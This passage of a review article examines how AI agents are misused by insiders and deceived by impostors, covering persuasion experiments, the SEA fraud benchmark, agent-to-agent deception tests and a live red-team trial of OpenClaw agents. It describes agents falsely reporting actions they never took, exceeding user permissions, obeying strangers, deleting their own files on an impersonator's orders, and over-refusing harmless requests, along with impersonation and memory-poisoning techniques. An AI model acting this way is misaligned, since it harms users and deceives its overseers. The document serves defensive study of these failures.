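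The first simulation also stopped at a draft email. DTEX says it did not try to complete every stage of an insider theft, since it already knew the agent could send an email. Elsewhere in the advisory, it says agents controlled from a phone can search for data, collect it, remove it and cover their tracks in under half an hour, but neither of the simulations it describes includes covering tracks.

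### What the monitoring software could not see

One of DTEX's aims was to test its own product, and the gaps it reports are more informative than the timings. A company that admits to blind spots in its own product is probably describing them accurately, although DTEX also offers new features to fix them.

The most serious gap was that the software on the work computer never recorded what the "employee" had asked for, because the researchers gave the instructions on a phone that the company did not monitor. The software also could not show directly which files the agent read before building the archive. DTEX suggests that the agent may have used material already in its context, but says this needs further testing. The software also attributed the archive's creation to a core Windows process, although Cowork had made it.

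The software did record the agent starting up, its connections to Anthropic's servers and the transfer of the archive. It could also read messages that the browser plugin sent to the model to find a button or text field on a page. DTEX says these messages reveal, almost word for word, what the agent was trying to do at each step. An investigator could therefore reconstruct much of what the agent had done in Salesforce without knowing who had wanted it done or why.

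The missing instruction matters because a careless employee, a dishonest one and a thief with the employee's phone could all leave the same traces on the computer. CyberScoop points out that an organisation that does not log its prompts may be unable to tell whether an agent malfunctioned or followed a malicious instruction. The usual answers are prompt logging and behaviour analytics, which learns what is normal for each user and flags departures from it. These are of limited help when the prompt comes from an unmonitored phone or the employee routinely downloads sensitive files.

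DTEX's simulations used tasks that honest staff do every day, such as summarising sales records and archiving files, so an agent had no reason to refuse. The simulations did not test what Claude would have done if the employee had openly said that the data was for a competitor. They also did not include a security team trying to catch anyone, so they did not measure how often a company would notice.

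Desmond connected the results to a known hiring problem. Western technology companies have received many applications from people who secretly work for the North Korean government and want the salary, the access or both. Anyone hired this way is an insider with a real contract and a real login, and Desmond worried that the employer would also give them an AI agent. This is a forecast, and DTEX gave no example of it happening.

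### Insiders who changed an AI system or asked one for advice

In May 2025 somebody inside xAI appears to have tampered with the company's chatbot, Grok, which began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions on 14 May had directed it to give a particular response on a political topic, and that the change had bypassed the company's usual code review. xAI did not name the person responsible or give a motive. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

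This was insider misuse, according to xAI, but an unusual case. The person changed the developer's own instructions rather than asking an agent to fetch files or lying to it about who was asking, so Grok had no higher-ranking instruction to follow instead. The effects were also obvious to anyone who read the replies, and users on X commented on them before xAI explained the cause. An employee using an agent to steal data would have no reason to be so conspicuous.

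An AI tool played a smaller part in a criminal case that US prosecutors announced in December 2025 against two brothers who had worked for a contractor that supplied software to federal agencies. According to the indictment, the contractor fired both men in February 2025, and one of them then deleted about 96 databases of government information. Prosecutors allege that about a minute after he deleted a Department of Homeland Security database, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system's logs.

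If the allegation is accurate, the tool gave advice, much as a search engine might have. Prosecutors did not allege that it had access to the databases or deleted anything. The damage depended on the brothers' ability to get into their employer's systems after they had lost their jobs, an old failing unrelated to AI. The question about the logs matters as evidence because it suggests that the person asking knew the deletions were wrong.

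### The OpenAI recording device

A case that prosecutors brought in October 2026 involves an agent inside the workplace, though the alleged crime was physical eavesdropping. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announces that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, is charged with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. On 30 September, staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in a conference room for executives. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan put it there about two days earlier. No court has yet ruled on the charge.

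The allegations involve two AI systems. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, reports from court documents that Alfozan allegedly asked an internal OpenAI productivity agent which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met its outside partners. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), drawing on the BBC's account of the complaint, dates the questions from 17 August to 16 September and says they also covered the addresses of OpenAI's buildings, the rooms' calendars and the places where the company's leaders met.

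The other system was a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife, whom the complaint does not charge. Prosecutors say the account had identifying details in common with his own, and that between 24 and 30 September somebody used it to ask for help building, installing and hiding a recorder. The court documents do not name the chatbot, and Gioino reports that it is unknown whether it was OpenAI's own ChatGPT.

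If the allegations are true, the questions about rooms were misuse of a workplace agent. Alfozan had legitimate access to the agent, and prosecutors say he used it to prepare an act against his employer, allegedly without deceiving the agent. Each question could have come from an employee trying to book a meeting, so a check on single requests would have given little reason to flag any of them. The suspicious feature was a month of such questions from someone who had no authority to use the executives' room.

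It is not known whether OpenAI noticed that pattern at the time. Fortune asked the company whether the questions had triggered any alert before staff found the device, but had not received an answer when it published Gioino's article. In the published account, the investigation began when staff found the device, and the questions became evidence later. It is unclear how much the agent contributed. The same information might have been available from a company calendar or a walk around the building. The complaint does not need to rule this out, because the charge concerns the recording.

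OpenAI also used its models in the investigation, but in a narrower role than some summaries imply. It told the BBC that it had used them to "understand the device and where it had come from", according to Bot Mutiny. *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (Bonifacic, 2026) likewise describes them as helping to work out what the device was. The evidence pointing to Alfozan is more conventional. Security cameras placed him near the room on ten days in September, and a camera that OpenAI and the FBI had arranged by 5 October showed him looking behind the television. The same day, security staff searched an unattended bag and found his wallet, his identity card and a second recording board.

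Nobody has shown that the device recorded a conversation, because investigators could not recover or decrypt any of its files. The Justice Department described the contents as encrypted, but Gioino reports that the FBI agent wrote in the affidavit only that they "may have been" encrypted.

The allegations have grown since the arrest. In October OpenAI said that it had "no indications" at that time of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reports that prosecutors later claimed Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files. Neither action requires an AI agent. OpenAI's statement and the prosecutors' claim may both be accurate, since a company has many confidential files that are neither code nor customer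 records.

Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, told the BBC that the allegations seemed "wholly out of character" and asked the public to withhold judgement. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that Alfozan was later released on a $1 million bond. In a motion of 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, citing what they called extensive communications with Saudi officials. The hearing was due on 3 December.

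### How many cases involve a workplace agent

No case in this group establishes that a malicious employee used a workplace agent against an employer. An employee allegedly did so in one case, but the agent is said only to have answered questions about meeting rooms. In that case and the contractor case, an insider also allegedly asked an AI system for advice. The chatbot was outside the employer's systems in the first case and may have been in the second. Binance is the only case of hijacked accounts, and DTEX's two simulations are the only staged test. The change to Grok's instructions fits none of these categories because the insider altered the AI system and did not use it to reach anything else.

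This small number of reported cases is weak evidence that such misuse is rare. An employer that catches someone collecting client files through an agent can fire that person without disclosing it, and only some disputes reach a court. If the employee's requests resemble normal work, the employer may never find out. The OpenAI case became public because a staff member found a physical object behind a television, and a theft carried out entirely through an agent would leave no such object.

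## Controlled experiments on persuasion and false identity

Case reports can't show how often a pretext works or which part of it mattered. Experimenters can count failures as well as successes and change one feature of a message while keeping the rest the same, but they have to invent the victim, the money and usually the attacker.

### Persuading a chatbot

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested whether seven principles of human persuasion also make a chatbot comply with requests it should refuse. The principles included authority, scarcity and commitment, which is the tendency to act consistently with what one has already agreed to. Across 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. They compared each persuasive prompt with a control prompt that made the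 same request without the principle. The model complied with 33.3 per cent of the control prompts and 72.0 per cent of the persuasive ones. Commitment had the strongest effect. Once the model had given a mild insult, it always gave a harsher one when asked.

The researchers describe the GPT-4o mini study as preliminary, and that model is now several generations old. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger version of the experiment on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which reason before they answer, though newer versions have since replaced these models too. In 126,000 conversations, all about making regulated drugs, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent. Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, although two of the increases were not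 statistically significant.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the design. Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models refused to discuss only some of the time, which left room for compliance to rise. Compliance with the control prompts, which differed from one another, ranged from 19 to 57 per cent. That range is wider than the increase from any single principle, including the 36 points that commitment added, so the surrounding details of a prompt seem to matter at least as much as the principle it uses. The researchers warn against using the results to rank the principles.

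These chatbots had no tools and no control over anyone's money, and the user was the one trying to persuade them. The experiments therefore resemble the espionage group's role-play with Claude more than a stranger's attempt to deceive someone else's agent.

### A simulated fraudster and a personal assistant

*SEA*, a benchmark published in November 2026 by He, Han and colleagues, tests how agents respond to an attacker they don't know. Each model acts as the personal assistant of a fictional user, with access to more than 30 simulated apps, including ones for payments, messaging, shopping, travel and office work. All the apps draw on one detailed profile of the user, so the agent has information it can use to check the attacker's claims. In some tasks the agent also has its own spending allowance, which the attacker can try to obtain.

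Another language model, GPT-5.4, played an attacker posing as, for example, a relative. The attacker could send messages to the agent but could not change the agent's instructions or plant text in the results of its tools, so any payment resulted from the agent's response to the conversation. The researchers wrote the plots with advice from anti-fraud specialists and spent about an hour on each. A typical plot began with a small, believable expense and worked up to larger sums or a request for a password.

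The benchmark has 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, divided equally among four levels of difficulty:

- **Level 1:** The attacker knows almost nothing about the user, and anyone the agent contacts tells the truth.
- **Level 2:** The attacker has basic family details, and contacts still tell the truth.
- **Level 3:** The attacker knows such things as recent payments and medical history, and the agent cannot reach anyone to check the story.
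- **Level 4:** The attacker has the same information, and accomplices answer the agent's calls and messages and confirm the story.

Level 4 resembles the takeover of a staff account, because a colleague who messages that account to check a request would be writing to the attacker.

He and colleagues measured the money or information lost, the share of checkable claims that the agent checked, the turn at which it recognised the attack, the attack success rate, and the number of times the agent claimed to have done something it had not done. They counted an attack as successful if the agent made an unauthorised payment of any size or gave away credentials.

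Every model failed some of the tasks. On the Chinese tasks, attack success ranged from 16.9 per cent for GPT-6 to 84.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and averaged about 54 per cent across eleven models. Ten of the models also did the English tasks, with attack success ranging from 38.8 to 94.4 per cent. The table gives selected results in per cent, and its last column comes from a separate set of harmless requests.

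| Model | Attack success, Chinese | The same, with injected instructions | Attack success, English | Claims checked, Chinese | Harmless requests refused, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9 | 42.5 | Not tested | 13.8 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1 | 68.8 | 43.1 | 9.5 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with safety prompt | 0.6 | 45.0 | 16.3 | 15.8 | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0 | 15.6 | 40.6 | 17.9 | 37.5 |
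| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 11.5 | 5.0 |
| GLM-5 | 61.8 | 56.2 | 53.7 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5 with safety prompt | 36.9 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 31.8 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0 | 82.5 | 72.5 | 31.6 | 5.0 |
| Seed-2.0 | 79.4 | 85.6 | 94.4 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3 | 86.2 | 90.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after defensive training | 38.8 | 51.3 | 41.3 | 24.7 | 5.0 |

Results in one language were a poor predictor of results in the other. GPT-5.4 did much worse in English than in Chinese, while Gemini 3.1 did better in English. Attacks set in the workplace succeeded in 31.7 per cent of Chinese attempts and 65.0 per cent of English ones. He et al. attribute these differences to language and culture. But they designed the two sets of tasks separately, with different apps and characters, so the English workplace plots may have been better.

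### Why checking did not protect the agents

The agents had standing instructions to verify suspicious requests independently before acting, but they seldom did. On the Chinese tasks, the eleven models checked an average of about 14.5 per cent of the claims they could have checked, and none reached 32 per cent.

DeepSeek-v4 checked most often, yet attacks on it succeeded in 75.0 per cent of tasks. Some of its failures were due to the accomplices. In one published conversation at level 4, it used all five available ways of checking, received false confirmation and sent six payments totalling $6,550. According to He and colleagues, agents went ahead with more confidence after an accomplice had backed up the story.

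Accomplices and unreachable relatives cannot explain all the failures. DeepSeek-v4 failed 120 of the 160 Chinese tasks, and only 80 were at levels 3 and 4, so it must have failed at least 40 of the other 80, in which a truthful contact could have exposed the story. The scoring helps explain this, because one unauthorised payment is enough for the attack to succeed, and an agent that checks fewer than a third of the claims has many chances to make one.

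Some agents resisted attacks while checking very few claims. GPT-6 and Seed-2.0 checked the same share, 13.8 per cent, but attacks on Seed-2.0 succeeded nearly five times as often. GPT-5.4 checked even less and still had one of the lowest attack success rates, but it was also cautious with honest people. In the harmless tasks that He and colleagues gave the agents, a real contact made a reasonable request and everyone the agent could ask confirmed it. When these tasks were in Chinese, GPT-5.4 refused 45.0 per cent of the requests and completed only 27.5 per cent. GPT-6 did not take this test, so it may be similarly reluctant to carry out honest requests.

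An agent could also distrust a request without doubting the identity of the person making it. In another published conversation, GLM-5 declined to use a link that asked for payment-account details, because hospitals do not handle insurance that way. It then told the person posing as the user's mother to ask for money directly whenever she needed it.

Attack success rose sharply between levels 2 and 3, and He et al. conclude that the ability to verify a story is the agent's main defence. The design does not isolate that cause, because at level 3 the attacker also has far more personal information and the plots grow from at most three steps to between five and eight. Levels 3 and 4 are easier to compare because the attacker has the same information in both. Adding accomplices at level 4 made a difference, but its size varied by model.

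### A safety prompt and injected instructions

He and colleagues then added five security rules to the instructions of GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, such as checking a person's identity through a separate channel before any transfer. With these rules, GPT-5.4 failed one of the 160 Chinese tasks, down from 29. It refused more of the harmless Chinese requests but completed the same share of them as before.

The safety prompt gave much less protection when the attacker inserted direct commands to the agent among its ordinary messages. On the Chinese tasks, these injected commands raised attack success against GPT-5.4 from 18.1 to 68.8 per cent without the prompt, and the rate was still 45.0 per cent with it. On the English tasks, the prompt lowered the success rate of injection only from 72.5 to 70.6 per cent. A developer who tested the prompt only against a deceptive story would have greatly overestimated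 its protection.

Against Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, attacks succeeded less often when the attacker added commands. The success rate fell from 35.0 to 15.6 per cent in Chinese, and it also fell in English. He et al. suggest that the commands made the model more cautious. This result fits OpenAI's argument that a plausible story is harder to catch than a blunt command. The GPT-5.4 result does not, because the same story worked nearly four times as often against that model with blunt commands added. Eight of the eleven models did worse on the Chinese tasks under injection.

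Most models nevertheless lost less money per task. Qwen3-8B's average loss on the Chinese tasks fell from 3,536 to 891 yuan, although attacks succeeded slightly more often. He and colleagues explain that abrupt commands cut short the gradual build-up to larger requests, so an agent either pays a small amount early or refuses. However, the average losses of GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 rose from below 70 yuan to more than 400.

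### Protective steps that never happened

Some agents claimed to have acted when they had not used any tool. For example, an agent might tell the attacker that it had called the police. Anyone who relied on the conversation alone would think the police knew about the fraud.

The safety prompt lowered GLM-5's attack success rate on the Chinese tasks from 61.8 to 36.9 per cent, but raised its unfounded claims from 187 to 221 over the 160 conversations. The prompt also led it to do more real checking. On the harmless Chinese tasks, it verified and then completed 82.5 per cent of requests, up from 10.0 per cent. GPT-5.4's unfounded claims fell from 64 to 52 with the same prompt.

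He and colleagues argue that much of Claude Opus 4.6's apparent safety came from such false claims, because it made 195 of them on the Chinese tasks. The totals don't establish this, since DeepSeek-v4 made 246 and still failed three-quarters of the tasks. They also include false statements that the agent had sent money, a different kind of error from inventing a call to the police. To support the argument, the researchers would need to report how many attacks failed because the agent pretended to act.

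### Training a model to resist

The researchers also tried to train a better defender from Qwen3-8B, the model that had done worst on the Chinese tasks. Their method, META-SEA, uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for checking claims and resisting pressure, and to penalise it for risky actions such as transferring money. GPT-5.4 played the attacker and revised its plots based on earlier attempts. Qwen3-8B also practised on honest requests, so that it would not learn to refuse everything. The researchers kept the 320 benchmark tasks out of the training.

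Attack success against the trained model fell from 84.3 to 38.8 per cent in Chinese and from 90.0 to 41.3 per cent in English. Its unfounded claims on the Chinese tasks fell from 120 to 37, even though these claims did not affect its rewards. It completed 87.5 per cent of the harmless Chinese requests, usually after checking them, and refused 5.0 per cent. Its scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. Other methods reduced attack success against the same model less. Training it on examples of its own good responses reduced attack success to 56.3 per cent, and a safety prompt that another model wrote and refined reduced it only to 73.8 per cent.

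This is a large improvement for a small model, but attacks still succeeded in more than a third of the tasks, and in about half when they included injected instructions. He and colleagues describe its defence as comparable to that of closed commercial models. On the Chinese tasks it came close to Claude Opus 4.6, but attacks on it succeeded about twice as often as attacks on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was also the attacker in both training and the final test, so the trained model may have learned to resist GPT-5.4's style of attack in particular.

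### Appeals to an earlier agreement and to authority

A SEA plot combines false identity, urgency, emotion and personal detail, so the results do not show which of these influenced the agent. Boots tried to test cues separately in the October 2026 test of agents deceiving agents. The test had 1,260 episodes, all using Qwen3-4B, which is about half the size of Qwen3-8B. The agents prepared fictional briefs about an event or a resource, and software outside the model kept the true records of the evidence and what the user had approved.

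For the main comparison, Boots built 60 matched pairs of episodes. In each episode, the receiving agent had agreed to help prepare a brief, and another agent later asked for the brief to be released outside the organisation, a release the user had not approved. The two episodes in a pair had the same earlier conversation, facts, request and permissions, and differed only in how the message ended. One ending asked the receiving agent to consider the proposal on its merits, and the other cited the earlier agreement as a reason to go ahead.

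The recipient asked for the unauthorised release in 26 of the 60 episodes with the neutral ending (43.3 per cent) and in 58 of the 60 with the appeal to the agreement (96.7 per cent). In 32 pairs the appeal turned an acceptable response into an unauthorised request, and it never did the reverse. The agents still got the facts of the brief right. In the office example, the agent would have produced correct quarterly figures and then tried to send them to someone the manager had not approved.

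The pairs were so closely matched that the change in wording must have caused the difference. It is less certain that the idea of a prior commitment was responsible. In the example Boots prints, the neutral ending invites scrutiny, while the appeal names the outside release. Either feature could have contributed, and Boots acknowledges that the appeal may have made the request seem more relevant or more like an instruction. Testing several wordings of each version would help separate these explanations.

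The agents made unauthorised requests in all 60 episodes that had no earlier exchange, so the agreement itself did not make them reckless. Boots cautions that this comparison changes much more than one cue, but it suggests that Qwen3-4B tended to exceed its permissions without special persuasion.

That tendency also spoiled one of the tests of authority. A sender claimed an official role in half of the episodes. Where the user had not approved the action, the agents requested it in every episode, with or without the claim, so the claim could not have raised the rate. A separate test asked whether the claim would get an agent to mark an unsupported fact as verified. No agent did so in either condition, so the test detected no effect. Neither result shows that the agents resisted authority.

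*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found that a version of Qwen3-4B did respond to false authority. The experiment simulated a market in which some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses put fake credentials, invented reviews, warnings about competitors or injected instructions in their descriptions. The researchers compared how many payments those businesses received with and without the manipulation.

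Fake credentials and invented reviews led Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to pay more to the dishonest businesses. Injected instructions often redirected every payment from these two models and GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Agents that resisted manipulation did not necessarily compare offers carefully. In a separate test of the same market, every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, and Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. A dishonest business might therefore have gained more by replying quickly than by claiming a fake award.

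Later work from the same group also gives reason to doubt that stronger models are nearly immune. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a simplified market with one buyer and one seller, GPT-5.1 sellers sometimes accepted losing deals when buyers gave strange pretexts that a person would probably dismiss. Without such pretexts, all 1,000 negotiations between two copies of the model ended in a deal that benefited both sides.

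### Safeguards between cooperating agents

Boots also compared ways of protecting an agent from a misleading partner, using 80 hostile episodes for each. In the baseline, the agent could see which service had sent each message, and it made unauthorised requests in 47.5 per cent of episodes. Showing it where the claims in a report had originally come from raised the rate to 76.25 per cent. Boots does not establish why the rate rose, but the source of a claim has no bearing on whether the user had approved the action.

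A third safeguard gave the recipient the results of trusted checks on the evidence, together with instructions to compare each action with the user's permission. Unauthorised requests fell to 15.0 per cent. The agents completed all 80 matched tasks that involved no attack under every condition, and half of those tasks required an action the user had approved, so the safeguard did not work by making the agents refuse everything. Boots did not test the checks and the instructions separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

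In every condition, a gateway outside the model compared the agent's requests with the user's actual permissions and blocked all the unauthorised ones. This result follows from the design, because the gateway had an exact list of what the user had approved. Ordinary office permissions are rarely so precise. A rule may allow the finance manager's agent to email files without specifying which files each auditor should receive, so a gateway could allow a harmful message that met the rule.

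### False claims that pass through several agents

A false claim can also reach an agent through honest partners that repeat it. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested this in November with 1,080 further runs on Qwen3-4B, many of them in workflows of twelve cooperating agents.

One experiment tested whether a false claim became more convincing when several publishers repeated it. The recipient agent always saw three reports that relied on the same unsupported source. It wrongly marked the claim as verified in 45 of 60 cases when one publisher had issued all three reports, and in 47 of 60 when they came from different publishers. That difference is too small to show that using different publishers had an effect. However, the agents accepted the false claim in every event brief even with a single publisher, so only the resource briefs could have shown an increase.

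False corroboration may work better when an attacker can answer the agent's questions. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports a test on a live internal platform in which many agents disclosed information to fake accounts that vouched for one another. The publishers in Boots's study only repeated a claim, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

Letting agents publish their reports for others to use also made no measurable difference. Violations reached 40.0 per cent of the agents further along the workflow whether or not publication was allowed. Agents could still communicate privately in both conditions, which gave the false material another way to spread.

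Corrections produced the clearest benefit. All twelve agents received a notice that the original source did not support the claim. One version also named the later reports that had relied on that source. Naming them reduced the share of decisions that remained invalid from 14.4 to 8.1 per cent. Agents given this version also repaired 36 of the 63 reports that had been wrong at the start, compared with 16 when the notice named only the source. The longer notice may have helped simply by giving more relevant instructions, but either way, a correction should identify the documents that need changing.

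After every kind of factual correction, all the coordinating agents still requested an action that the user had not approved, and the gateway blocked every such request. Some notices included the user's current permissions and an instruction to check each action against them, but this had no demonstrated benefit. The safeguard that cut unauthorised requests to 15.0 per cent in the earlier experiments included trusted checks as well as reminders, and the reminders may not have been enough by themselves. Clearing the agents' conversation history did not reliably help them recover either.

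### From simulated attacks to working systems

Comparisons within these experiments are more likely to carry over to real systems than the absolute success rates, because those rates depend on who designs the attack. In the SEA experiments, human-written plots succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 31.3 per cent for the best set written by language models. The model-written plots often asked for too much too soon or referred to details that did not exist.

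GPT-5.4 played the attacker in every SEA conversation and gave up after five refusals in a row. A human fraudster could return the next day with another story, or could be less patient and less consistent than the model. He et al. acknowledge that a different attacker model might also produce different results. The senders in Boots's experiment had even less freedom, because the software limited what they could change in a message.

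SEA's simulated apps leave out multi-factor authentication, delayed payments and limits on repeated requests, which a working system may have. The tools listed in the agent's instructions also include no way to ask the user to approve a payment. Any of these defences might stop a transfer after the agent has believed the attacker's story. The tasks also leave out cloned voices and fake video, which could help an attacker. SEA's success rates are therefore best read as measurements of the model's judgement, and a bank or an employer would need to test the whole system to estimate its losses.

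The problem of scale is greatest in Boots's work. Every agent in both sets of experiments used the same version of Qwen3-4B, set to always select the most likely next token. The sixty episodes show how reliably that model responded to the chosen wording in two kinds of briefing task, but not whether a larger model would respond the same way. The marketplace results give reason to expect large differences between models.

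The main results in SEA also are subject to random variation, because they come from a single run of each task. When He and colleagues repeated a small part of the benchmark three times, the standard deviation of attack success averaged about seven percentage points. The full results should be steadier because they cover more tasks. Even so, GPT-6 had 27 failures on the Chinese tasks and GPT-5.4 had 29, a difference too small to show which model is safer.

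Scoring is a smaller concern for the main findings. SEA's software calculated losses, checks and attack success directly from the record of what the agent did, and Boots's software also scored the agents' requests by fixed rules. SEA used a language model only to judge when an agent recognised an attack and whether it claimed an action it had not taken. On 100 sampled conversations, the model's judgements of unfounded claims agreed well with those of two doctoral students, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It sometimes counted conditional statements that the students let pass, so the totals for unfounded claims may be slightly high. Meincke and colleagues relied more heavily on a language model, using one to rate how far each answer in their 2026 study complied. Its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of human raters.

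## Trials with live agents open to many people

In most of the experiments described so far, each agent started afresh on a simulated task, and software or another language model produced the attacker's messages. In a live trial, an agent runs for days or weeks with real tools, and what one person gets it to write in its notes can affect how it treats the next. It deals with people who have different rights over it, such as its owner and a stranger in the same chat. The testers improvise, and often try something else when the agent refuses. But nobody holds the conditions constant, so a live trial seldom shows which part of a tester's approach made it work.

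### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six working agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, tools and a schedule. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, access to the group chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine, on which it could run any command.

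An OpenClaw agent stores its memory in text files, and the software adds the main ones to the model's context on every turn. The agents could edit all these files, including their own operating instructions, so anyone who persuaded an agent to change a file could influence what it did days later.

Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled its permissions. The owner and non-owners could write to it in the same chat. The agent's instructions named the owner, but the model had no dependable way to check who was typing.

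OpenClaw's security guidance advises against this arrangement, because the software is meant for a single user and strangers should not have access to its chat channels. The researchers also removed the usual restrictions on tools. The trial therefore shows how such agents can fail when someone deploys them carelessly. A well-configured office system might block some of the attacks.

Not all of the paper's eleven case studies describe successful deceptions. One describes two agents helping each other to download a research paper, and another describes a provider's service cutting off replies about Hong Kong politics. Two concern wasted resources. In one, a pair of agents exchanged messages for about an hour at a non-owner's request, and in the other, ten emails with large attachments disabled a mail server. The cases closest to social engineering involve obedience to strangers, private data,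 emotional pressure and false identity.

### Obeying strangers

One researcher, who owned neither of the Claude agents, asked them to list, create and transfer files and to run commands. They did most of it, even when the researcher gave no reason and the request didn't benefit the owner.

Another researcher approached Ash, one of the Kimi agents, about an email that had gone missing through a technical fault. He did not claim to be the owner, but he blamed the agent for a breach of privacy, said that time was short and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash gave him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine.

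Shapira and colleagues tested private data more directly with Jarvis, another Kimi agent, whose mailbox they filled with the personal details of an invented owner. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number that one email contained. When a non-owner asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it, including the number and bank and medical details. The researchers had not marked the details as secret, but most sensitive information in real mailboxes isn't marked either.

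In another case, a non-owner asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it asked the non-owner twice for confirmation and then wiped its own mail program. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The SEA experiments found similar false reports of completed actions.

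### Emotional pressure and a false owner

Ash had published a post that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. The complaint was fair, but the researcher rejected every remedy as inadequate. Ash removed the names from its memory files, showed what it had removed and eventually agreed to leave the chat server. It could not leave because only an administrator could remove it. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but kept replying. It refused to delete its whole memory file. The episode ended when the owner told Ash that the server belonged to Ash, and Ash agreed to stay.

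Shapira and colleagues suspect that training a model to be helpful and to respond to distress made this possible, but they did not test this. The gradual rise in demands resembles the commitment effect that Meincke and colleagues measured.

In the most damaging case, a non-owner impersonated Ash's owner. Ash had refused his request for sensitive information about other people and referred him to the owner. He then changed his display name to the owner's. This failed in the same channel because Ash detected that his user ID, a number that Discord keeps constant, did not match the owner's. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the display name. On his instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

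Putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions would partly solve this on Discord. Shapira and colleagues point out that the problem would be harder to solve for an agent that works across several services, where no single identifier applies to a person on all of them. After the two weeks ended, one of the researchers used the same kind of impersonation to get Ash to send a fabricated, defamatory warning to its email contacts.

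Another attack depended on Ash's lasting memory, so an experiment that clears the agent's memory between tasks could not have found it. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for the chat server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher later edited the rules to add instructions that did not serve the owner. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, but the researcher reworded them after each refusal until Ash complied. Ash removed people from the server and, without prompting, gave the link to another agent.

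### Approaches that failed

The agents also resisted many attempts to misuse them. One refused to pass on a hostile message to other agents, although the researcher tried encoded text, text inside an image and false configuration commands. Ash refused to forge an email's sender, even when the researcher described the task as a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had already disclosed the private emails, refused to alter the stored copies, although it had the technical access to do so.

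In another test, a researcher emailed both Claude agents from a personal address, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the story, but they checked their judgement by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the email said was stolen. A thief controlling that account would have given the same reassuring answer. The agents also rejected every other form of proof, so an owner who really had lost the account could not have regained their trust.

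After refusing a researcher's request to move files, one of these two agents also warned the other, which had complied, that the requests followed a pattern. The second agent said it would refuse in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this in its memory files, so it might not have refused later requests.

All the takeovers involved Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5. But the Claude agents had also run commands for strangers, and the researchers did not try the same attacks on both models, so the takeovers are only weak evidence that the Claude agents were safer.

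Shapira and colleagues set out to find vulnerabilities, for which one counterexample is enough, and did not document every failed attempt, so the paper does not estimate how often agents fail. Several researchers tried and failed to pose as the owner before someone found the approach that worked. Shapira and colleagues add that an agent's refusal in one of these simple tests does not mean the attack could never work.

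### An email agent that kept its secret

Another OpenClaw trial in the same month had the opposite result. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting readers of a popular technology forum to extract a secret file from an agent by email. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and had about fifteen lines of security instructions, which named the file and prohibited running commands from emails. In three days, 1,600 senders sent it 4,000 emails, including false emergencies, compliance audits and a claim to be an OpenClaw administrator, but none obtained the secret. By June, 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts without success, according to Willison (2026).

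Those attempts were not independent trials of equal quality, because most people sent a single message and many tried similar ideas. If they had been, no successes in 6,000 would put the true success rate below about one in 2,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker with twenty exchanges would be more dangerous than someone who sends twenty variations at once. Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training against injection is working, but would still not rely on that training where an attack could do irreversible damage.

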